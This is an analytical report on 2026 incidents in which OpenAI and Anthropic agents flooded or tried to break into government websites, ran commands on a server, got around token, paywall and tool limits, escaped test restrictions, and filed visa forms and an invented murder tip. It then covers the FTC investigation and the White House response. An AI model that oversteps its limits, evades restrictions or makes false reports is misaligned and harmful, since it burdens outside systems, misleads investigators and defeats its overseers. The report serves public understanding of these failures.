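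The archived address of the attempted break-in has no tag. The evidence linking it to OpenAI is the surrounding traffic, which used the same archive and the same part of the website on the same day. Transluce also attributed earlier use of Arquivo.pt to OpenAI's agents. This evidence makes OpenAI the likely source, but Huamani and Burke were right to write only that the agents appeared to come from there. OpenAI told them it was reviewing Transluce's findings. Its logs could show whether its agents were responsible, and the documents the FTC reportedly demanded include records of security incidents.

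### Probing at other agencies

Transluce found similar but milder activity on websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the SEC and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agents also targeted state agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. They used aggressive methods to collect data but did not hack the sites. Cable and colleagues have found no case in these datasets in which an agent reached information that was not already public.

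Transluce told the Associated Press that part of this activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", so the evidence does not support attributing the activity on every listed site to OpenAI. The datasets come from Arquivo.pt and urlquery.net, another public website, and would miss any agent that contacted a government site directly. The finding that no private data leaked therefore applies only to the traffic Transluce could see.

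In a more hostile episode, on 28 May and 9 June, agents sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, apparently while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attacks, which also seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI either, though the methods resemble those of agents that they do attribute to the company.

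### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's agents mainly caused trouble for government agencies by sending them things. On Thursday 8 October, the company told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas, which are for temporary visitors, through the public form on the department's website. The model submitted one in May and 19 in August. A department official gave those figures to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised or hacked its systems.

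The public learned the count from an official who was passing on what Anthropic had told the department, though the department could presumably compare the number with its own records. The next day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

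*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model submitted incomplete forms after practice environments failed to load. That explanation comes from one small news site, but it fits Anthropic's July disclosure that Opus 4.7 could not reach a mock company and switched to a real one with the same name. If it is right, the model made much the same substitution with the visa forms, with far milder results.

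Nineteen of the 20 forms went out in August, after Anthropic had published its report on the first three intrusions and knew that its tests could reach real systems. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that Anthropic had also begun a wider review of its models' activity in July. But the White House's AI task force said that Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September.

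### The false homicide tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages described the murder and included a form for tips.

The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had made up the sighting, and Anthropic pointed out that the page contained no description of a suspect.

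Anthropic's instructions ruled out destructive submissions, purchases, logins, new accounts and the use of personal data, but they did not tell the model to stay away from forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A false statement to murder investigators is arguably destructive, and a sensible person would have seen that. But Anthropic had sent a model to random live websites and told it to do things there, so someone should have expected it to come across a form with real consequences.

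Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* describing Anthropic's agents as "acting on their own". This is only partly true of the tip to the police, because Anthropic had asked the model to choose its own tasks and complete them, though nobody asked it to contact the police.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, almost 12 weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". The tip did no known harm because the website's spam filtering kept it from detectives, who could otherwise have spent time looking for a person who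 did not exist.

### The cases Anthropic left unnamed

Anthropic sorted the incidents in its report into four groups, one of which was form submissions. In the other three, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. A token is a string of characters, rather like a password, that a website gives to approved users.

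The link shorteners are the least worrying for outsiders because the limits Claude evaded were part of its own tool. Running commands on someone else's server is much more serious, and goes further than anything the agents are known to have achieved at the Education Department, where the attack failed.

Anthropic has not said publicly which of these cases involved the government, but it did say that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US. The State Department is federal and the Philadelphia police are local, so at least one state agency must also have been affected. That agency could have received an unwanted form or owned the server on which Claude ran commands.

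The company says that all the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the intrusions it reported in July and September. It has briefed the White House and notified each agency, so the agencies can dispute that judgement if it is wrong, but outsiders largely have to trust it.

### Why ordinary tasks went wrong

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The cases involving tokens and fees fit this description, and so do the visa forms if the practice environments really did fail to load. The false tip does not fit well, because nothing was blocking the model. It seems to have treated the form as just another one to fill in, regardless of who would read it.

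The way developers grade agents on research tasks is a plausible cause of this behavior. A question such as the one about school counsellors has a single correct answer, which an automatic grader can check without looking at how the agent found it. If agents find obscure facts more often by sending thousands of requests than by reading the right page, training will reinforce that method, much as it reinforced the cheating in OpenAI's exercise with the hidden program.

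Cable and colleagues infer from the benchmark match that the agents at the Education Department were being graded on whether they could retrieve niche information. They did not have access to the grading system, so its role in the incident is still a guess, though a reasonable one. Nobody has shown that a grader rewarded the visa forms or the false tip.

These incidents also required a live internet connection, which the companies may not have intended every agent to have. Anthropic's tip-writing model needed one because its job was to visit real web pages. It is less clear whether OpenAI meant its agents to have one. By 17 June, some of them had already used a flaw in the company's package server to get online, and a foreign web archive is an odd way to reach a page that an agent can open directly. The agents at the Education Department may therefore have been working around OpenAI's own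 restrictions.

After the October disclosures, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is also changing its training. Cutting access should prevent a repeat during testing, but it is a temporary fix because customers use agents on the live internet. Сизов reports that Anthropic considers its alignment training still insufficient for skills such as search and computer use, which customers use agents for.

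### The Australian Medicare breach

In June, the same month as the attempt at the Education Department, an OpenAI agent succeeded in breaching a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI's agents appear to have had similar aims in both countries. According to Сизов, they worked together to hack various websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information. If so, the Education Department may have fared better more because of its website's defences than because of any restraint by the agents.

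### Do "intrusion" and "unauthorized" fit?

News outlets described the September disclosures in different terms. Reuters' headline, *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), makes them sound almost routine. Elliott and Huo wrote that the agents had gained access to the SEC and Commerce Department websites "in unauthorized ways". *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) used the strongest language of the three.

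Some of the confusion comes from the word "unauthorized", which can mean either that an agent did something its developer never approved or that it entered a part of a system the owner had closed to it. Only the second is an intrusion in the usual sense. An agent can break its developer's rules while reading a public page.

The agents read public information at the SEC and the Census Bureau, so neither "intrusion" nor "unauthorized data" fits what is publicly known so far. Elliott and Huo's phrase may still accurately describe the manner of access, if the agents ignored limits on automated traffic or went online without OpenAI's approval. Breaking a website's terms of use can burden its servers and annoy its owner, but the data is still public. Most of the wider activity that Transluce found also involved reading public information.

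One request to the Education Department's website, and perhaps a few just before it, can fairly be called an attempted intrusion. The other 200,000 requests were an extremely heavy-handed way of looking up published statistics. DiMolfetta's "tried to hack" is therefore accurate about the conduct. On who was responsible, the headline goes further than the evidence supports, because Transluce's case against OpenAI is strong but circumstantial.

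The visa applications and the homicide tip were false submissions. The agents used public forms in the normal way and got no data out of them, so the word "breaches" in Curi and colleagues' headline is misleading for these two cases. The White House task force called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The tip was false, as "fraudulent" implies, but fraud usually also involves intending to deceive someone for gain, and no one has suggested that the model submitted the applications or the tip for its own benefit. Whether the FTC can act against a company over these incidents is a separate legal question.

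The stronger words fit some of the cases that Anthropic has described in the least detail. Running commands on a server through a software flaw is an intrusion, and the owner has restricted access to data behind a token or a paywall. If any of those systems belonged to a US government agency, Anthropic's agents broke into a government system. The State Department's assurance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the department's own systems.

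## Why did the Trump administration turn to investigation?

For most of 2026, the Trump administration asked AI companies to cooperate and declined to write safety rules for them. The FTC investigation ran alongside that policy. It had probably begun by mid-July, and it continued after OpenAI and Anthropic signed a self-regulation pledge at the White House on 29 September. The administration has not explained why it wanted both. Most plausibly, it opposed new rules but could hardly ignore the break-ins, which the FTC could investigate under an existing law. Hostility towards Anthropic may have contributed, though that would not explain why OpenAI received a demand too.

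### Hands off the rules

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order followed on 2 June, supported by a voluntary framework for government reviews. The administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework.

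The Trump administration had avoided setting general duties for all AI developers that companies could read in advance. Walker's description of the federal approach to regulating AI as largely hands-off is therefore fair if it refers to rules. But the administration had already used compulsion against Anthropic in June, when it imposed export controls that led the company to take its most powerful models offline.

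| Date in 2026 | Step | Legally binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| May | Three companies agree to early government access | No |
| 2 June | Executive order with a voluntary review framework | The framework is not |
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes |
| Probably June or July | FTC investigation begins | Only once the FTC issues demands |
| 29 September | White House pledge | No |
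| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | No |
| October | Task force warns companies about incidents | No |
| 14 October | FTC sends its demands | Yes, though companies can contest them |

### The White House pledge

The pledge is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

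*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training or deploying the most advanced models should have. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that problems get fixed.

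The accord's part about hacking describes the summer's incidents almost exactly, but the companies took on no legal duty to prevent a repeat. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, timetable or regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed only that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

According to Walker, the companies were already doing much of what they promised. The outside audit could still add something, because an auditor under the accord should assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, which METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in left out.

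After the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated its goal as achieved (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face a deception claim under Section 5. Such a claim would not cover the spring and summer incidents, which happened before anyone signed.

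### The Super Intelligence Force and its warning

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, four days after the FTC investigation became public. Its four leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and government personnel director Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

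Accounts differ slightly on the leaders' ranks. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Clayton and Ferguson lead the group together. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, names Clayton as chair and Michael as a vice chair.

The task force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no budget, and Congress has passed no law giving it power over anyone. The Justice Department has since set up a separate body with a similar name. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, describes that body as guarding against manipulation of the technology by "bad actors".

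The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its demands. It adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, and one of its three subjects, "model control and accountability", could cover rogue agent incidents, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan relayed.

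The task force's directive on incidents followed Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. The task force's four leaders warned all "SI companies" that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Axios called the directive a "reporting mandate" in a headline, but it has no legal force of its own. A White House task force cannot impose duties on private companies unless a law authorizes it to, and Congress has passed no such law for this one.

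The sentence of the warning that the leaders publicised does not define what counts as a delay, and Michael had not yet built the system companies would use to report breaches, hacks and other problems.

Companies still have good reason to comply because the task force's leaders have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue, and Michael's department is a major buyer of technology. Defying the task force by reporting an incident late would not in itself break the law, but it might attract the attention of an agency that could act under another law.

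### Ferguson's case against the companies

Ferguson has criticised the AI companies for what their agents did and for what their executives want from Washington. He warned that the humans who operate "rogue" AI are responsible for it, not the tools (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). On this view, a developer is not excused because nobody told the agent to break in.

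On 15 September, he also questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Antitrust law can stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they develop, so companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had called for the industry to slow down that month, warning that AI could soon lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet.

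According to Walker, Ferguson later said that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat", meaning rules that would let the leading companies block smaller competitors from catching up.

These complaints are compatible with each other and with a safety investigation. A company can exaggerate what its future models might do to humanity in order to win favourable rules, and still be careless with the agents it is testing today. Someone who distrusts new regulation can also consistently want to enforce an old law that applies to every business, because enforcement after the event does not require a start-up to obtain a licence before it releases a model.

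Investigation fits Ferguson's aims less well when it comes to remedies. A settlement with detailed safety duties could become a standard that smaller companies find expensive to meet, which would give larger companies some of the protection from competition that he wants to avoid.

The task force presents a similar problem. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, in which companies would write safety and security standards for their own industry. If the largest developers controlled it, they could write standards that suited themselves, and Ferguson would have helped to lead the task force that allowed it.

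Some evidence also counts against his account of the companies' motives. According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such risk disclosures are routine, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic's executives believe it. But frightening investors makes it harder to raise money, and the warning was in a prospectus that leaked, so it is unlikely to have been part of a campaign to panic the public.

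### How independent is the FTC?

Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while helping to lead the White House body that coordinates with them. He was also in the room when they signed the accord, as Stan noted. He should follow the evidence in the FTC investigation, but in his White House role he answers to a president who wants the companies' cooperation. This conflict could lead him to go easy on a company that pleases the White House or press harder on one that does not, though nobody has shown that he has done either.

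Congress designed the FTC to be somewhat independent of the president. In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without citing any of those grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and that September the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*.

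The question in that case was whether Congress can protect commissioners in this way. A ruling for Trump would let a president dismiss commissioners over policy disagreements, including disagreements about an investigation. A ruling for Slaughter would preserve the protection but would not by itself make the present FTC independent. Ferguson said after the dismissals that he had no doubts about the president's constitutional authority to make them, so he is unlikely to cite the FTC's independence as a reason to resist an instruction.

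In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency responded with a proposed policy statement on AI, which was open for public comment until 31 July 2026. The commission, which has five seats, voted 2–0 to publish it. Ferguson said that public comments would help the FTC produce a policy that advanced Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

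The proposal applies Section 5 to what AI systems tell people. The FTC argues that a company that secretly distorts its system's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving customers who expect objective and accurate answers. The agency also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. It singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to push companies into altering their models' output. Lawyers call this kind of override implied preemption, because it can apply even where Congress has not expressly overridden the state law. A policy statement expresses the agency's view, which courts can reject.

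This approach opposes state AI rules but claims fairly broad power for the FTC. It also gives the agency a reason to enforce Section 5 against AI companies, since the argument that states should defer to federal law is more persuasive if the FTC is enforcing that law. The proposal might help explain what the FTC was investigating before the Hugging Face break-in, because the agency was consulting on the proposal at about the time the investigation probably began, but no reporting has connected the two.

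### The case for overdue consumer protection

The simplest explanation is that the incidents deserved an investigation. The agents had harmed outsiders, and OpenAI's incomplete disclosures and the intrusions Anthropic missed had already shown that the government could not rely on the companies to report their own failures.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, is the best-known advocate of using existing law in this way. In Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026), she called for enforcing it against dangerous AI products. She did so on 13 September, before the investigation became public, so she was not endorsing the investigation. But if Khan and a Trump-appointed chairman both favour holding AI companies to existing law, a demand for documents does not need a partisan explanation.

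This account explains why the FTC would want the records well, but the timing less well, because the investigation probably began before the public knew about any rogue agents.

### The case for political pressure

Anthropic had been fighting the administration long before the FTC's demands. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, the day before the FTC sent its demands, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

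The strongest support for this explanation is an August ruling by a federal court in California. The court found that one part of the administration had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech by making a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The ruling did not concern the FTC. The appeals court's majority, by contrast, accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

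Officials have also been unusually open about their irritation. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now had doubts. The quarrel was over whether users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had received explicit government approval to release one of the models, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

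The FTC sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, and OpenAI's agents had caused the best-known break-in. An official who only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to investigate its main rival as well. Political hostility could still have affected the order of the FTC's steps or how hard it pressed each company. The FTC's later demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives, sent on the day the company was pitching its share offering, could look like a sign of that hostility.

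### The case for a substitute for legislation

The third explanation is that the investigation lets the administration look active without supporting a law. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the news came out the day after the accord. The news also came five weeks before the midterm elections, when the public was alarmed about AI agents. A subpoena sounds tough and requires no vote in Congress, and its results may not be public for a long time, if ever.

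Trump's requests to Congress support this argument. On the day of the accord he called for legislation, but according to Basu its purpose was to write the term "super intelligence" into law. Basu also described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the safety failures. Basu was criticizing the accord and did not call the FTC investigation a gesture, but the criticism would also apply to the investigation if it ended without consequences.

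The FTC worked on the case for weeks or months without announcing it, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Post* published its story. This is the main difficulty with the view that the investigation was a gesture. The demands also reportedly run to more than 50 pages, which would be a lot of work for the sake of appearances.

A real investigation can also substitute for legislation. Ferguson may sincerely want the companies' records, while the White House welcomes a response that creates no new rules. This explanation fits the available evidence better than the view that the probe is purely symbolic, and it does not assume that officials invented their concern about incidents that plainly happened.

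### What would settle it?

The date and wording of the FTC's internal authorisation would best help show whether the investigation arose from political pressure or ordinary enforcement. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic over its models' safeguards broke out in June, at about the time the investigation probably began. If the FTC authorised the investigation just after that and initially named only Anthropic, political pressure would be a much more likely explanation. Ordinary enforcement would be more likely if the authorisation came before the quarrel, covered several companies and described a specific consumer harm.

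Meta is another test case, because it signed the accord and has also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Officials called the investigation industry-wide, so one would expect the FTC to ask Meta for records at some point. If it never does, the agency would need to explain why, although Meta's incident may have been less serious.

If the two October demands became public, similar questions about incidents and safeguards would suggest that the FTC was treating the companies alike. Questions to Anthropic about its lobbying or its views on military AI would be much harder to justify as consumer protection, unless they related to specific claims the company had made to customers.

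The outcome will also provide evidence of the administration's motives, though more slowly. If the FTC files a detailed complaint or obtains a consent order based on the companies' records, the investigation will have been more than a gesture. If it ends without action while the administration continues to oppose binding rules, the case that it was a substitute for those rules will be stronger, although many sound investigations also end without charges. The evidence most damaging to the FTC would be a lenient settlement with Anthropic in exchange for an unrelated concession, such as one on the military's use of Claude.

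## What must the companies do once served, and how far can they resist?

A company that receives an FTC demand has to keep its records, meet the agency's lawyers, hand over what the demand covers and swear that nothing is missing. It can object, and the FTC can't punish a refusal without first getting a court order. The usual objections rarely succeed in court, so companies mostly win concessions by negotiating. Claims that the FTC is retaliating for speech have recently done much better. Anthropic has some basis for such a claim, though not a strong one, and OpenAI has less.

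### Authorisation, deadlines and documents

A civil investigative demand (CID) begins with a resolution by the commissioners authorising compulsory demands on a subject. Any one commissioner can then issue demands under it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023). In November 2023, the FTC adopted a ten-year resolution covering AI products and services. If the agency relied on it here, Ferguson could have issued the October demands without a new vote, and nobody could infer from the resolution's date why the investigation began.

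Under the U.S. Code, the FTC can issue a demand if it has reason to believe that the recipient has material relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, even if it doesn't suspect the recipient of anything. Each demand must state what conduct is under investigation and which law applies, describe the documents clearly enough to identify them, and allow a reasonable time to collect them. The FTC can serve the demand by hand or by registered or certified mail.

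| Step | Time limit | Date, if service was on 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with FTC staff | 14 days after receipt | 28 October |
| Petition to limit or quash the demand | 20 days after service, or before the return date if that is sooner | 3 November |
| FTC's ruling on a petition | 40 days after filing | 13 December, for a petition filed on 3 November |
| Handing over documents | The return date in the demand | Not public |

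FTC officials can extend the first two limits. In a 2026 case involving the American Academy of Pediatrics, Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* criticized the academy for meeting with staff 17 days after service instead of within 14. But it treated the academy's petition as timely even though it arrived on day 24, so staff had presumably extended that deadline.

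The FTC will normally consider only objections that the recipient raised at the meeting. The company must also bring people who know how it stores its records. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that would include someone who can explain where agent transcripts are stored, how long the company keeps them and how to search them.

By then, the company should have stopped any routine deletion of transcripts, monitoring alerts and employee messages that might be relevant. Destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. However, a recipient may stop preserving records for the FTC if it hears nothing in writing from FTC staff for 12 months, even if nobody has told it that the investigation is over.

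Large companies usually hand over documents in batches, which lawyers call rolling production. FTC staff can extend the deadline for a company that is making progress. They offered the academy extra time if it first answered two document requests. A similar deal with OpenAI or Anthropic might put incident reports and marketing materials first and leave most of the transcripts for later.

At the end of the process, someone with knowledge of the search must certify under oath that the company has produced everything demanded. Certifying this could be uncomfortable for Anthropic because its first search for intrusions missed one.

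A company can withhold privileged material, such as legal advice and work its lawyers prepared for litigation, but it has to log every item with its authors, recipients, dates and the factual basis for claiming privilege. It can't withhold material just because it is commercially sensitive. Privilege might cover parts of the companies' internal reviews of the break-ins, if lawyers directed them. It is less likely to protect anything the companies showed METR, because sharing privileged material with an outsider usually waives the privilege.

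If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

### Testimony

Witnesses testify under oath, in private. Apart from FTC staff and a stenographer, only the witness and the witness's lawyer may attend, unless everyone agrees to admit others. The lawyer can give confidential advice on any question but can't otherwise interrupt. The witness can refuse to answer only by invoking a legal right or privilege, such as the right against self-incrimination. If the witness invokes that right, the government can still compel an answer by granting immunity.

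The FTC can question named individuals or require the company itself to testify. If the company must testify, it picks people to speak for it. They must find out what the company knows, and their answers bind it. Company testimony would suit questions such as who saw the alerts about OpenAI's message board, since each executive may know only part of the answer.

### What stays secret

The FTC generally keeps its investigations non-public, so its repeated confirmation of this one is somewhat unusual. Material that companies produce under a CID is exempt from freedom of information requests. But the FTC can't withhold that material from congressional committees, and it can share the material with other law enforcement agencies, including state attorneys general, if they promise to keep it confidential.

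A petition to quash, by contrast, becomes a public record, as does the FTC's ruling, apart from any parts the agency agrees to keep confidential. Petitioners commonly attach the demand, as the academy did. A petition from OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore reveal the text of its demand to the public, including investors, which gives a company selling shares a good reason to settle its objections quietly.

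### Events since 15 October

OpenAI has said it will "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). This commits OpenAI to very little, because the rules already require it to meet FTC staff and try to resolve disputes.

When the FTC confirmed its 26 October demands for testimony from Anthropic executives, its spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name the companies. Anthropic is the only company publicly identified, but that doesn't mean the FTC singled it out. Curi still saw the demands as support for a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

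A news search on 6 December 2026 found no petition to quash from either company and no developments after the testimony demands. The ordinary deadline for challenging the October document demands had passed more than a month earlier. The companies may have accepted the demands, negotiated narrower ones or obtained extensions. The search wasn't exhaustive, so it could also have missed a petition.

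### Burden, relevance and jurisdiction

Courts give the FTC wide latitude to investigate. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court compared the agency's power to a grand jury's and said it can investigate on mere suspicion that someone is breaking the law, or just to assure itself that nobody is. Courts will generally enforce a demand if the subject is within the agency's authority, the requests are reasonably definite and the documents are reasonably relevant.

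A company that objects to a subpoena as too burdensome must show more than expense. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court asked whether compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder the company's normal operations. Anthropic has already searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, so it would struggle to argue that searching them is impossible. It could more plausibly object to reviewing them all for privileged or private material and handing them over. FTC staff would probably accept a sample, or the transcripts of confirmed incidents, long before a judge had to decide.

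The companies would find it hard to argue that questions about security incidents and safeguards are irrelevant to an investigation of possible consumer harm. They could more easily resist requests outside that subject, but nobody has reported any.

The companies could also argue that consumer protection law doesn't cover an agent's attack on a stranger's server, but even if they are right, that is unlikely to stop the demand. The academy made a similar argument about its medical guidance, and Ferguson replied that it had confused the FTC's power to enforce the law with its wider power to investigate. He was ruling on his own agency's demand, but he could cite court decisions going back decades that let agencies gather the facts needed to decide whether they have jurisdiction.

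### Retaliation and the Media Matters case

In 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that large companies' advertisements had appeared beside antisemitic posts on X. X's owner, Elon Musk, responded with lawsuits, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri issued demands that courts later blocked. The FTC sent its own demand in May 2025 as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. Federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it on 15 August 2025, finding that the FTC had probably issued it in retaliation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

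The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) to suspend the injunction while it appealed. The court refused by two votes to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Its order addressed when a recipient can sue and what it has to prove, which are questions that would also arise in a suit by an AI company.

Normally, a recipient can't challenge a demand in court until the FTC tries to enforce it. The court made an exception because the demand was already harming Media Matters' speech. Other groups had stopped working with it, and its staff had held back from reporting on the FTC. If the organisation had to wait, the FTC could have left the demand in place indefinitely without a judge ever reviewing it.

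To win a retaliation claim, a recipient must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government responded in a way that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. In the Media Matters case, the FTC disputed only causation. The judges pointed to two years of lawsuits and demands against Media Matters, the breadth of the FTC's requests, and hostile remarks by people Ferguson had hired. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. The FTC's demand had also left out the legally required explanation of what the agency was investigating, which it supplied seven weeks later.

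Judge Justin Walker dissented, noting that the 2023 article hadn't mentioned the FTC and that nobody with power over the demand was on record as having commented on Media Matters before the investigation. The majority stressed that its view was preliminary and referred to the case's "presumably unique fact pattern".

There will be no fuller ruling in this case. The appeals court heard argument on 13 April 2026, and a week later the FTC asked it to dismiss the appeal because the agency had withdrawn the demand. The court dismissed the appeal on 4 May, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The FTC also promised in a settlement not to issue a comparable demand, according to Bensur's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* (2026).

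The FTC and Media Matters explain the withdrawal of the demand differently. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC wanted to avoid a damaging precedent. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew the demand, along with those to two other groups that track misinformation, after settling what it called related claims against advertisers. Both explanations may be true, but the FTC withdrew the demand days after a difficult hearing, which favours Media Matters' account.

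The October 2025 order has still had influence. On 7 May 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked FTC demands to two medical groups, the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), finding that they were likely to win their retaliation claims, according to Wolfe (2026) in Reuters. He relied on the Media Matters order, according to Erin in the Morning's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Government Has Animus Towards Trans People*. The American Academy of Pediatrics had a similar suit before another judge, but the FTC withdrew its demand on 22 June, before that judge ruled, according to the docket in Hefter (2026), *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*.

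A withdrawal doesn't always end the matter. The FTC also withdrew its demand to WPATH, but the agency and several states pursued an enforcement action in Texas, according to the FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). A company that defeats a demand could still face a lawsuit in a court it didn't choose.

### Would the case help Anthropic or OpenAI?

Anthropic could make an argument with some of the same elements, starting with its Pentagon dispute and the California ruling on retaliation. Ferguson has also accused AI companies of trying to panic the public, which is a complaint about what they say. As in the Media Matters case, he was talking about a broad group and didn't name the company.

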